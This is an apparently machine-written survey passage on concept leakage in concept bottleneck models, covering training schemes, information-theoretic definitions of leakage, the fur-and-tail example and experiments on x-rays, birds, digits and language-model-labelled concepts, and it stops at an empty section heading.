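# Concept leakage in concept bottleneck models and the faithfulness of concepts extracted by language models

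## Concept bottleneck models and what makes a rationale faithful

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model that makes a decision in two steps. It first describes the input in terms of concepts, which are properties with human-readable names such as "bone spurs present", and then decides from those concepts alone. Developers therefore present the concepts as the reason for the decision. Concept leakage undermines this explanation because it means that the concept values contain information beyond what their names describe. A decision that appears to depend on bone spurs may then depend partly on other, unnamed information. Researchers first studied leakage in image classifiers, but it is now also a concern for text, because large language models can read a document or a user's query, list its concepts and pass the list to another system that decides.

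### How the model works

For example, radiologists grade the severity of osteoarthritis on knee x-rays using the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, looking for bone spurs, a narrowed joint space and a few other findings. An ordinary neural network predicts the grade directly from the pixels, so it doesn't show a doctor why it gave a high grade. A CBM first predicts a score for each finding from the pixels, then predicts the grade from those scores. The doctor can read the scores, and if one indicates a bone spur where she sees only a blemish on the image, she can change it and get a new grade.

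A concept encoder g maps the input x to k concept values, ĉ = g(x), and a label predictor f maps those values to the decision, ŷ = f(ĉ), so the whole model is f(g(x)). The hats mark predictions, while c and y are the true concepts and the true label. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues named the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) and gave a simple way to build it from a standard network, which is to resize one layer so that it has one unit per concept and add a loss that pulls each unit towards its concept. Researchers had already built such models for faces and animals in 2009, but ordinary networks later overtook them in accuracy.

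g can pass either hard or soft concepts to f. Hard concepts are yes-or-no values, while soft concepts are probabilities or the raw scores (logits) from which a network computes probabilities. An encoder that gives "bone spurs present" a probability of 0.7 passes on 0.7 in a soft model and 1 in a hard one. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) notes that developers use soft models more often because they predict the label better. Some definitions also include the training method. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues use "hard" for CBMs with yes-or-no concepts and independent training, and "soft" for those with probabilities and joint training.

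Independent and joint training are two of the three schemes that Koh and colleagues compared. Write Lc for a loss that measures the gap between predicted and true concepts, and Ly for one that measures the gap between predicted and true labels. Each scheme minimises a sum over the training examples:

| Scheme | Concept encoder g | Label predictor f |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | minimises Lc(g(x), c) | minimises Ly(f(c), y) |
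| Sequential | minimises Lc(g(x), c), then stays fixed | minimises Ly(f(g(x)), y) |
| Joint | minimises Ly(f(g(x)), y) + λ Lc(g(x), c), together with f | minimises the same sum, together with g |

Independent training fits f to the true concepts, but f receives the encoder's imperfect predictions when the model is used. Sequential training removes this mismatch by fitting f to those predictions. Joint training also lets the label loss change the concept values. It will move a value slightly away from its named concept if this lowers the label loss by more than it raises the concept loss weighted by λ. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network, and as λ grows without limit, it approaches the sequential scheme.

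A concept intervention replaces the predicted value ĉ_j of concept j with the true value c_j, keeps the other concept values fixed, and runs f again to measure the change in ŷ. This change shows how the model uses the concept, not whether the concept causes the outcome in the world. For example, swelling may help predict arthritis without causing it, so correcting the swelling value can make the predicted grade more accurate even though reducing the swelling would not cure the knee.

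When concepts are represented as logits, the procedure also requires choosing a logit value, because "true" has no obvious equivalent. For their sequential and joint bird models, Koh and colleagues set each logit to its 95th percentile in the training data if the concept was present and to its 5th percentile if it was absent. They also changed related concepts together, so one answer about wing colour set every wing-colour concept.

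### What the first experiments found

Koh and colleagues tested the design on two datasets. One held 36,369 knee x-rays from 4,172 patients, with ten concepts that recorded bone spurs, joint space narrowing and sclerosis (hardened bone) at different places in the knee. The other held 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts for traits such as wing colour and beak shape.

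Crowdworkers had labelled the bird concepts inconsistently, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data had black wings, they labelled every crow as having black wings, even if its wings were hidden in the photograph. An encoder trained on such labels has to predict some attributes that it can only infer from the rest of the bird, so its "black wings" prediction does not always indicate that black wings are visible.

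| Model | X-ray grade (root-mean-square error, scale 0 to 3) | Bird species (share wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential CBM | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint CBM | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On x-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network. On birds, the bottleneck did reduce accuracy, but joint training recovered most of the difference. These results were encouraging at the time because earlier work had suggested that models using named concepts would not be highly accurate.

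Interventions mostly worked too. Supplying the true values of just two x-ray concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model gained most when all ten values were replaced, which makes sense because its label predictor had been trained on true values. But a joint x-ray model with weak concept supervision (λ = 0.01) got slightly worse when given true values, and the main joint bird model did not benefit from interventions either. Feeding the bird model's label predictor probabilities instead of logits restored the benefit, but raised the error without intervention from 19.9% to 22.4%. If a concept value represented only whether bone spurs were present, correcting it should not make the predicted grade worse. Part of the explanation may be that the label predictor had never received true values during training. But Koh and colleagues also found that the concepts in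 the weakly supervised x-ray model were less well aligned with the true ones.

Concept bottleneck models (CBMs) seemed to provide reasons for their predictions by design, because the label predictor receives only the concept values. One could edit the value for joint space narrowing, see the predicted arthritis grade fall, and state that the model would not have predicted severe arthritis without the narrowing. The usual alternative was to train a probe, a small classifier that tries to read a concept off a finished network's internal activations. Probes on the ordinary bird-classification network got 9% of concept values wrong, against 3% for the bottleneck models. Even an accurate probe shows only that the network contains the information, not that it uses it.

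In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) summed up the expectations for concept bottleneck models as interpretability (people can tell which concepts matter for the label), predictability (the concepts alone are enough to predict the label) and intervenability (correct concept values improve the decision). Within a year of the original paper, they concluded that jointly trained models seemed to fall short on all three.

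### Faithful and plausible reasons

Whether the concepts are really the reasons for a model's prediction is a question of faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish from plausibility. An explanation, or rationale, is plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it reflects how the model reached its prediction. They give the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but false, she may be worse off than with no explanation.

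Two of their warnings apply directly to CBMs. The first is that people should test any claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" before they trust it. Researchers once treated attention weights, the numbers by which a language model weighs the words it reads, as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on that. The second is that helping users does not prove that an explanation is faithful. Suppose a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users will learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and will make better decisions, although the highlights have no connection with how the system reached its answers.

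That second warning applies when interpreting user studies. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran two, with 705 people in all, for *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* In one, participants classified emails as fraudulent or legitimate. They were right 76% of the time unaided, 81% when they saw the model's verdict and 83% when they also saw its concepts, but the last two figures do not differ significantly. Concepts did help on the emails that the model got wrong, where people who could see (but not edit) the concepts were right 68% of the time, against 55% for people who saw only the verdict. Across both studies, the gains appeared only under certain conditions, such as when people found the task hard and could easily identify the concepts. These results are decent evidence that concepts can be useful, but they cannot show whether the concept values mean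 what they appear to mean.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for measuring how faithful an explanation is for a particular model, task and kind of input, rather than treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Any explanation that people can read simplifies the computation behind it, so it is always possible to find an input on which the two differ. A graded measure seems right for CBMs, since leakage also varies in degree.

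### Two conditions, and why the architecture secures only one

The displayed concepts are the reasons for a decision only if two conditions hold. First, the decision must depend on the input only through those concepts (the bottleneck condition). Second, each displayed value must represent the concept it is named after (the meaning condition).

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish causal from semantic faithfulness, and treat concept leakage as a problem of semantic faithfulness. They imagine a variable named "sports" that also encodes gender. Editing the variable changes the output exactly as the explanation predicts, but its name does not mention gender.

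The architecture of a CBM can guarantee the bottleneck condition. If f takes ĉ as its only argument, nothing else about x can reach the decision, and one can confirm this by reading the code. The guarantee no longer holds if developers add a side channel, a path that gives f information about the input outside the named concepts. They have a reason to add one whenever the concept list is incomplete. The language model that Madsen and colleagues built at the company Guide Labs has such a path and reports its share of each prediction as a residual. A network that predicts the concepts and the label side by side from the same input is worse, because editing the concepts doesn't change the label, even though the concepts may be perfectly accurate.

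A model's architecture cannot guarantee the meaning condition. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a trained network whose last step is linear and whose internal activations a have d dimensions but vary along only m directions. The construction replaces the concept encoder's final layer with a random matrix that has at least m rows, then applies an invertible function such as tanh to each output. The outputs are given names such as "yellow belly" and "black crown". The label predictor can invert the function, solve the linear equations to recover a, and apply the network's original last step, so its predictions match the original network's exactly. The bottleneck condition holds because everything passes through the "concepts", but their names don't describe what the values represent. Random projections also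 reached competitive accuracy in the paper's experiments.

In practice, CBMs are trained on concept labels, which tie each value to its name only loosely. Koh and colleagues took low concept error as a sign of alignment, but their x-ray models had a concept error of about 0.53 on concepts scaled to a standard deviation of one. The square of that error is about 0.28, so the models left more than a quarter of the variance in the true values unexplained, though some of it is surely noise in the radiologists' readings. For yes-or-no concepts, the usual accuracy check is even less precise, since it counts both 0.6 and 0.9 as "yes" while a soft model passes the difference to f. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found that such differences can help predict the label even when the encoder has never been trained on it. They doubt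 that hard concepts fully prevent leakage, whereas Parisini and colleagues hold that leakage is impossible under their definition of hard CBMs.

The meaning condition can fail because a concept's value is wrong, as when the encoder reports a necktie that is not there, or because the value carries extra information. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) treats avoiding each failure as a separate requirement for a faithful CBM. Extra information is harder to notice because the visible values may all look right. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts record. Training may therefore cause the model to encode signs of spread in the value for tumour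 grade. A clinician who corrects the grade would then unknowingly also change what the model has stored about spread.

### When language models supply the concepts

Koh and colleagues named annotation as the drawback, since somebody has to label every training example with every concept. Developers now hand much of this work to other models. In *Language in a Bottle* (2022), a language model writes the list of concepts for an image classifier, and CLIP, a model that places images and text in a common space, scores how well each concept fits each image. Moreau and colleagues asked Claude 4.5 Sonnet for concepts that would tell news categories apart, then set each concept's value using its similarity scores with the article's text and picture. Their baseline CBM reached 98.1% accuracy, against 98.5% for a similar model without a bottleneck. At a much larger scale, Madsen and colleagues labelled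 over a trillion tokens of text with a library of more than 33,000 concepts.

The accuracy of such labels depends heavily on the material. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared machine labels with the reference annotations on three image datasets. On bird photographs, the best labeller, Grounding DINO, reached 97% precision and 90% recall. On simple computer-made shapes, CLIP reached only about 30% on both. More capable labellers now exist, so these figures may be out of date, but the paper's result about downstream predictions is more lasting. A CBM trained on CLIP's scores for the shapes still predicted the final label almost as well as one trained on the true concepts (an F1 score of 0.96 against 0.99), although its score for concept accuracy was 0.31 against 0.99. The two models would have seemed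 nearly equal to anyone who looked only at their decisions.

Schmalwasser and colleagues point out that random labelling errors can cancel out, but a labeller that always reports "sky" and "clouds" together teaches the encoder to confuse them. According to *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), existing methods mostly treat the language model's labels as fixed and ignore how uncertain it was.

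Most new uses also have no expert answers to compare with. In the news experiment, Moreau and colleagues measure leakage against "true" concept values that are themselves similarity scores. A router, which chooses the language model that should answer a query, might record "the query is about Rust" (the programming language) as its reason for picking an expensive model. That reason is sensible, but the concept's value might also rise with the query's length or difficulty, and nobody can check this without a sample of queries labelled by hand.

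## How a concept value can carry more than its name says

Researchers define leakage in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. They usually measure uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If half the animals in a set of photographs are cats and half are dogs, someone who hasn't seen a photograph has one bit of uncertainty about the species in it. A clue that always identifies the species carries one bit of information about it, while a clue that is equally common in cats and dogs carries none. Most clues fall in between. If 90% of the cats but only 10% of the dogs have pointed ears, knowing whether an animal has them leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so ear shape carries 0.53 bits of information about the species.

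In symbols, I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B), where H(A) is the uncertainty about A and H(A|B) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows B. This quantity depends on how reliable a numerical difference is, not on its size. Two scores that differ only in the second decimal place can carry as much information as a yes and a no, if the difference always goes the same way.

### Task leakage and interconcept leakage

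Write Ci for the true value of concept i, Ĉi for the value that the encoder assigns to it, and Y for the label. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, builds on Parisini and colleagues and others to distinguish two forms of leakage:

- Task leakage: I(Ĉi;Y) > I(Ci;Y). The concept value carries more information about the label than the true concept does.
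- Interconcept leakage: I(Ĉi;Cj) > I(Ci;Cj), for some other concept j. The value carries more information about concept j than the true value of concept i does.

Suppose a router's value for "the query is about Rust" also rises with the difficulty of the query. This is task leakage if difficulty affects which model should answer. If the value rises whenever the user asks for help with a bug, and "the query is about debugging" is another concept on the list, this is interconcept leakage. The concepts i and j have to be different because a yes-or-no concept's own true value removes all uncertainty about it, so no other value can carry more information about it.

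### The fur-and-tail example

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe an animal classifier that has the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the true concepts can't separate them. But the encoder can score fur slightly above tail when it recognises a cat, and tail slightly above fur when it recognises a dog. With cats and dogs equally common, and some illustrative scores, the example looks like this:

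| (fur, tail) | Cat | Dog | Information about the species |
|---|---|---|---|
| True concepts | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 bits |
| Soft values | (0.90, 0.88) | (0.88, 0.90) | 1 bit |
| Rounded values | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 bits |

Anyone reading the soft values would correctly conclude that both animals have fur and a tail, and the usual accuracy check would give the encoder a perfect score. Yet the label predictor f can identify the species every time by subtracting the tail score from the fur score and multiplying the result by a large weight. A weight of 230 turns a difference of 0.02 into 99% confidence that the animal is a cat. If f receives logits instead of probabilities, the difference is about ten times as large, so a weight of about 22 is enough.

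A correct intervention can then make the prediction wrong. For example, a dog might have a fur score of 0.88 and a tail score of 0.90. Replacing the fur score with its true value, 1, makes it higher than the tail score, so f switches from "dog" to "cat" with near certainty.

Joint training favors this arrangement. For a concept that is present, the usual concept loss in nats is −ln p, where p is the encoder's score (one bit is 0.69 nats). An encoder that gives every animal the scores (0.90, 0.90) has a concept loss of 0.21 nats. Lowering one of the scores to 0.88 raises that loss by about 0.02 nats, but can cut the label loss from 0.69 nats, the loss of a fair guess between two species, to almost zero. The change therefore lowers the total loss for any concept-loss weight λ below about 31. Havasi and colleagues point out that setting λ below 1 makes the problem worse.

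In principle, even a very large λ doesn't remove the incentive to leak. Halving the gap between the scores halves the λ-weighted penalty, and the smaller gap still carries the whole bit. But f then needs a weight twice as large for the same effect, so in practice noise in the scores and penalties on large weights limit how small the gap can get.

Leakage can also arise when training does not reward it. Mahinpei and colleagues explain that a concept probability depends on how far an input lies from the encoder's boundary between "present" and "absent", so the scores preserve part of the arrangement of the data. An encoder trained only to detect fur may give long-haired cats higher scores than short-haired dogs because the cats are clearer examples of fur. f can learn to use this pattern in sequential training but not in independent training, although the scores contain it in both cases.

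### Counting the values together

Definitions that take one concept at a time can overstate or understate how much the concepts reveal together. In the table, the fur and tail scores each carry one bit about the species, but together they also carry only one bit. Suppose instead that an encoder gives cats equal scores, either (0.90, 0.90) or (0.88, 0.88), and dogs unequal scores, either (0.90, 0.88) or (0.88, 0.90), with each option used half the time. Neither score alone then carries any information about the species, so there is no task leakage by the definition above, yet the pair determines the species.

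In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) avoid both problems by defining leakage as I(Y;Ĉ|C), where C and Ĉ are the full lists of true and predicted values. This is the information the predicted values add about the label once all the true values are known. It equals one bit for both encoders. The definition also separates gains from losses. If a value loses half a bit about the label because the encoder predicts its concept badly, but gains half a bit from the background of the photograph, a comparison of totals would show no task leakage.

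None of these definitions considers how f uses the information. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) found almost no leakage in one architecture, but only because that architecture predicts the label from the image rather than from the concepts. Low leakage therefore doesn't help if the model fails the bottleneck condition.

### When the concept list is incomplete

The fur-and-tail code is so profitable because the two concepts leave the species completely open. CBMs rest on the assumption that this doesn't happen. Havasi and colleagues call it the Markovian assumption and write it as I(Y;X|C) = 0, meaning that once someone knows the true concepts, the input X adds nothing further about the label. To measure how nearly a concept list meets the assumption, they define a completeness score:

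completeness = I(Y;C) / I(Y;C,X)

The numerator is the information the true concepts carry about the label, and the denominator is the information the concepts and the input together carry about it. The score is 1 if the concepts contain everything relevant and 0 if they contain nothing relevant. If the photographs determine the species, "fur" and "tail" alone score 0, and adding "pointed ears", with the frequencies given earlier, raises the score to 0.53. Adding "vertical pupils" would raise it to 1 if every cat and no dog had them.

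The incompleteness of the concept list also sets an upper limit on leakage as Makonnen and colleagues define it. The encoder computes its values from the input, so they can't add more information about the label than the input does, and I(Y;Ĉ|C) can't exceed I(Y;X|C). At most 0.47 bits can leak if the list includes ears, and none can if it includes pupils. Even when the list is complete, information can still leak between individual concepts. For example, the fur score could encode the shape of the pupils, which would mislead anyone who read it as a statement about fur.

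Nobody can compute the completeness score exactly for photographs, so Havasi and colleagues estimate it with a side channel. They train a model that has extra, unnamed yes-or-no values alongside the named concepts. Then they compare how well the model predicts the label when it infers the extra values from the input and when it infers them from the named concepts alone. If it predicts equally well both ways, the named concepts were enough to predict the label.

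They tried this on the bird photographs and on hospital records from 17,289 patients, where the label was an early-warning score from 0 to 15 and the concepts were findings such as "severe fever". The completeness score approached 1 on both datasets as they added groups of concepts. On the birds, it reached 1 while the accuracy of predictions from the true concepts was still rising. They attribute this to concept labels that hold information missing from the photograph, such as the colour of a belly that the camera didn't catch. Such a concept helps predict the species but doesn't raise completeness, which concerns only what the input could add.

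Espinosa Zarlenga argues that incomplete concept lists are normal in real applications, because labelling many concepts is expensive and it is hard to know in advance which ones a future task will need. Without "scales" on the list, for example, reptiles are hard to identify. He doesn't think automatic concept discovery solves this. Models built on discovered concepts still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, and he takes this as a sign that their lists lack relevant information. That inference is plausible but not certain, since badly predicted concepts would also lower accuracy. He concludes that a model with an incomplete list needs some leakage to be accurate, and that a controlled form of it can be benign.

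Leakage can also occur when no concepts are missing. Havasi and colleagues concluded that their soft models leaked with the full concept lists for the birds and the hospital records, which were complete. They attribute this to encoders that predict each concept separately. "Fur" and "scales" exclude each other, but an encoder that can't distinguish them may give each a probability of 0.5. A hard model that draws the two values independently will then report both coverings a quarter of the time and neither a quarter of the time. In a soft model, f can learn that two scores of 0.5 mean "one or the other". The scores help because they carry information about a combination of concepts that the separate yes-or-no values can't express.

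### Why hard concepts limit leakage without ruling it out

Rounding removed the leak in the fur-and-tail example, and Havasi and colleagues hold that hard CBMs avoid leakage. Makonnen and colleagues say that leakage still occurs with hard concepts, though less strongly, and *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* warns that irrelevant hard concepts can pass information about the class to f. Part of the disagreement comes from definitions. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), for instance, defines leakage as the information about the label that soft concepts add to hard ones. Training matters too, because Havasi and colleagues fit f to the true concepts in their hard models, so f never learns to use any code that the encoder's values contain.

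Hard values can hold less information than soft ones. Identifying one of 200 equally common bird species takes 7.6 bits. A single soft value, stored as a 32-bit number, can take more than eight million different values between 0.5 and 1, all of which round to "yes". That amounts to 23 bits, about three times what is needed to encode the species. A hard value holds at most one bit, but eight hard values allow 256 combinations, which is enough in principle to encode every species, and the bird models have 112 such values.

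Hard concept values can have the capacity to encode extra information without leaking any. A hard value that always matches the true concept carries the same information as that concept, so hard values can leak only through their errors. Suppose a dataset has equally many cats and dogs, all with fur, and an encoder marks fur as present for every cat but absent for a fifth of the dogs. Its "fur" value carries 0.11 bits about the species, whereas the true concept carries none.

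A code that identifies every bird species would need very few concept errors. Even if all 200 species had the same true values for all 112 concepts, an encoder could distinguish them by getting a different pair of values wrong for each species. There are 6,216 possible pairs, and two errors per photograph would still give a concept accuracy of 98%. Koh and colleagues' bottleneck models got 3% of the bird concepts wrong, so an error rate in the normal range doesn't rule out such a code.

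Training is unlikely to find it, however. To flip a hard value, the encoder has to push a score from 0.90 to just below 0.5, which adds 0.59 nats to the concept loss instead of 0.02. If it did this for the fur of every dog, this would lower the total loss only for λ below about 2.4, compared with 31 for the soft code. Rounding also gives gradient descent no slope to follow, because a small change in a score usually leaves the rounded value unchanged.

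The experimental evidence for leakage through hard concepts is weaker than some citations of it imply. Mahinpei and colleagues defined concepts as random cuts through the space of digit images and used the hard values to predict whether a digit was even. Accuracy rose from 56% with one concept to 78% with a hundred, which shows how much information about the data a long list of meaningless hard values can contain. But which side of a cut an image falls on is a true fact about the image, so the true values of these concepts contain the same information, and by the definitions above it need not be leakage.

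### Sufficient and minimal values

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective. The concept loss trains the encoder to produce a value that predicts the concept, but no term in the loss requires the value to exclude other information. In the worst case, they argue, one value could encode the entire input and still satisfy the objective.

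They use two terms from statistics. A value is sufficient for a concept if it keeps all the information about that concept. It is minimal if it keeps only that information, which they write as I(Ĉi;X|Ci) = 0. If a fur score is minimal, someone who already knows whether the animal has fur can learn nothing more about the photograph from the score. Ordinary CBM training optimizes only for sufficiency, and their proposed fix adds a penalty that encourages minimality.

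A minimal value depends on the input only through its own concept, so it can have neither task leakage nor interconcept leakage. A value can also have neither without being minimal. For example, a fur score that varied with the weather in the photograph wouldn't be minimal, but it would have neither kind of leakage if the weather had no connection with the species or the other concepts.

The worst case is less of a danger in a standard soft CBM, where the value is the predicted probability of the concept. The concept loss is lowest when the score equals the actual probability given the image, so using the decimals to encode something else raises the loss, though the increase can be tiny. If annotators marked fur as present in 90% of similar images, moving the score from 0.90 to 0.88 raises the expected loss by only 0.002 nats, a tenth of the increase in the fur-and-tail example.

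A long list of soft concept values also filters out little information, as the random "concepts" of Schmalwasser and colleagues showed. *VLG-CBM* (2024) shows that the expected squared error in reproducing any linear classifier on a network's internal representation falls linearly as the number of random concepts grows, reaching zero once that number equals the number of dimensions in the representation. Developers who lengthen a list to make it more complete therefore also make room for more information that the concepts' names don't describe.

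Full minimality is a demanding standard because it rules out even well-calibrated uncertainty. A well-calibrated encoder gives a furry animal a lower fur score in a blurred photograph than in a sharp one, so the score carries information about blur. If dogs move more than cats and their photographs are blurred more often as a result, the score also carries information about species, even though the encoder is only estimating the probability of fur and does so correctly.

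## Experiments with known concepts that exposed leakage

Leakage is easiest to detect when researchers know the true value of every concept. They can train one label predictor on the true values and another on the encoder's values, then compare the two. If the second predicts the label better, it must be using information that the true values don't contain. If it doesn't, leakage may still be present, because errors in the encoder's values can offset the gain from leaked information.

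### One concept at a time

Margeloiu and colleagues made this comparison in 2021, using the same knee x-rays as Koh and colleagues. They cut the list of ten concepts down to one and trained a separate model for each. A single finding at one place in the knee says fairly little about the overall grade, so the errors should have risen sharply. As a benchmark, they predicted the grade from the recorded value of that one concept. The table gives root-mean-square errors:

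| Label predicted from | One concept (range over the ten) | Tenth concept only | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint CBM | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Sequential CBM | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Independent CBM | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint models hardly got worse. The one that kept only the tenth concept had an error of 0.44, the same as Koh and colleagues had reported for an ordinary network without concepts. The lowest error possible using only the tenth concept's true values is 0.80, so this model was in effect an ordinary network whose one internal value had been given a medical name.

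Noise in the recorded concepts could explain some of the surplus. An encoder might average out the radiologists' mistakes and so predict the grade better than their readings do, without leaking label information. But the sequential encoder learned from the same readings, and its error on the tenth concept was 0.75. The two models differ in whether the label loss could change the concept value, so most of the surplus must come from that difference.

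Margeloiu and colleagues described the sequential models as performing about as well as the true concepts, but the models' errors were lower on nine of the ten concepts, by as much as 0.09. Averaged-out noise could explain a gap of that size, but so could leakage that occurs without any label loss, which other researchers demonstrated within months.

The size of the joint models' surplus depends on λ, the weight on the concept loss, as Margeloiu and colleagues acknowledged. They used λ = 1 for the x-rays. Parisini and colleagues later varied λ on several datasets and found that leakage fell as λ rose but never reached zero in soft models. In one of their synthetic tasks, the label was "yes" if either of two concepts was present. With λ at 0.01, the values for the first concept were distributed more like the label than like the concept. Parisini and colleagues also note that removing up to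 90% of the bird concepts left accuracy essentially unchanged in concept embedding models, a later design that represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number.

### Concepts unrelated to the label

Mahinpei and colleagues, also in 2021, tested whether leakage requires joint training. They took images of handwritten digits, removed every 4 and 5, and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. The label was whether the digit was even, and the two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts were false for every image, so a predictor that used their true values could do no better than chance.

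They trained the encoder on the two concepts without showing it the label. Then they froze the encoder and trained a second network to predict the label from the encoder's two probabilities. This second network was right 69% of the time.

To explain the result, they measured each image's position along the direction in which the images varied most (the first principal component). That position alone predicts whether a digit is even with 86% accuracy. Its correlation was −0.72 with the probability for "is a 4" and −0.67 with the probability for "is a 5". The two probabilities therefore carried approximate information about the image's position.

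This is an extreme case, because an encoder that has never seen a 4 can't have learned what one looks like. A less extreme experiment in the same paper used points with two features, divided into three groups that served as the concepts. The encoder identified the right group 87% of the time. The label depended partly on where a point lay within its group, so the true groups predicted it with only 74.5% accuracy. The encoder's outputs predicted it with 95.9% accuracy, close to the 99.3% that a network reached from the features directly. When Mahinpei and colleagues squeezed the outputs into the range from 0 to 1, a technical choice unrelated to the meaning of the concepts, less information leaked and their accuracy dropped to 89.5%.

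They also compared hard and soft values for the random, meaningless concepts described in the previous section, using images of 0, 1, 6 and 7. These are their average accuracies at predicting whether a digit was even:

| Random concepts | Hard values | Soft values | Surplus (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% | 3.4 |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% | 8.4 |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% | 9.4 |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% | 14.1 |

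The rise in the hard column may not be due to leakage. The amount by which the soft values exceed the hard ones is better evidence of leakage, and it grows as the list gets longer.

The experiment also shows that a CBM's accuracy is poor evidence that its concepts matter. Mahinpei and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts Parkinson's disease from "increased tremors". The predicted probability of tremors might predict the diagnosis very well even if tremors and Parkinson's were barely correlated in the data. Debole and colleagues later extended the test of irrelevant concepts to check a whole bottleneck. They add concepts in order, starting with those whose true values correlate least with the label, and compare the predictions made from the concepts' true values with those made from their predicted values.

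Mahinpei and colleagues think the surplus information can help reveal that a concept list needs revision. They imagine a shop where people buy only acidic grapefruit and small apples. "Is a grapefruit" and "is an apple" don't predict sales, because about half of each fruit sells, but soft values for these concepts might. An expert could investigate and replace them with "is an acidic grapefruit" and "is a small apple", which predict sales perfectly.

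### A missing concept

To study incomplete concept lists, Mahinpei and colleagues generated three independent random numbers for each example, each equally likely to be positive or negative. The three concepts were whether each number was positive, and the label was whether at least two of the numbers were positive. The model received seven features computed from the numbers. The researchers then left the third concept off the list.

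The two remaining concepts determine the label when they agree, which happens half the time. When they disagree, both labels are equally likely, so the best possible accuracy is 75%. The best possible AUC (the chance that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one) is 0.875, and a network trained on the two true concepts achieved it. A jointly trained CBM with the same two concepts had an AUC of 0.999.

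The other two values contained information about the missing concept. Each value alone predicted it, with AUCs of 0.75 and 0.74, where 0.5 is chance. Each value still identified its own concept with an AUC of at least 0.97, so an ordinary check of concept accuracy would have found little wrong. Restoring the third concept reduced the leakage, but each value still predicted the other concepts with an AUC of about 0.65, even though the concepts were independent.

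An obvious remedy is to add an unnamed value that can carry the missing information. Mahinpei and colleagues added one to the two-concept model, hoping that it would represent the missing concept. Its AUC for that concept was 0.4 on average, with a spread of 0.4 between runs, and they concluded that it didn't align consistently with the concept. That average is hard to interpret, because nothing fixes the sign of an unnamed value, and an AUC near 0 means that the value identifies the concept almost perfectly with the sign reversed. The stronger evidence against the remedy is that the two named values still predicted the missing concept, with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69. The extra value could hold the missing information, but training did nothing to keep that information out of the named values.

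Mahinpei and colleagues also tested concept whitening, a method that makes a network's internal dimensions uncorrelated and rotates some of them towards named concepts. On images of the digits 1 to 6, they aligned one dimension with "is a 1" and another with "is a 2", and left out "is a 3". A small network could then predict any of the three concepts from any single dimension with over 95% accuracy, whereas always answering "no" would be right about 83% of the time. The method's purity checks did not detect this because they reduce each dimension, which is a grid of numbers, to a single number. Uncorrelated quantities can also depend on each other. For example, a number drawn evenly from −1 to 1 is uncorrelated with its square but determines it. The result comes from a single run, which Mahinpei and colleagues chose because most runs failed to align both concepts well.

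Later work supports the main finding that incomplete concept lists increase leakage. Parisini and colleagues adapted the three-number task and added four image datasets, then trained soft CBMs with and without some of the concepts at three levels of λ. Models with incomplete lists leaked more in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The study also identified a cause of leakage that the 2021 experiments had not isolated. When the label depended on the concepts non-linearly but the label predictor was linear, leakage increased in seven of nine comparisons. The encoder apparently compensated for the linear predictor by encoding part of the answer in the concept values. This matters because developers often choose linear predictors for interpretability.

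*Measuring What Matters* applied the approach to machine-made concepts in 2026. Its benchmark consists of computer-drawn robots of two types, with a known rule linking body parts to type. In one test, a language model wrote the concepts and CLIP scored them. The researchers replaced selected scores with a standard high or low score, depending on whether the model's own answer was yes or no. This kept every answer the same and removed only the finer differences between scores. Accuracy on the robots concerned fell by 7.8 percentage points, the same drop as when the researchers entered the true answers. A CBM trained on the true concepts lost no accuracy. The researchers concluded that the models with machine-made concepts relied on leakage. Part of the drop may instead have occurred because the label predictor had rarely received such extreme scores in training.

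### Accurate concept values from the wrong part of the input

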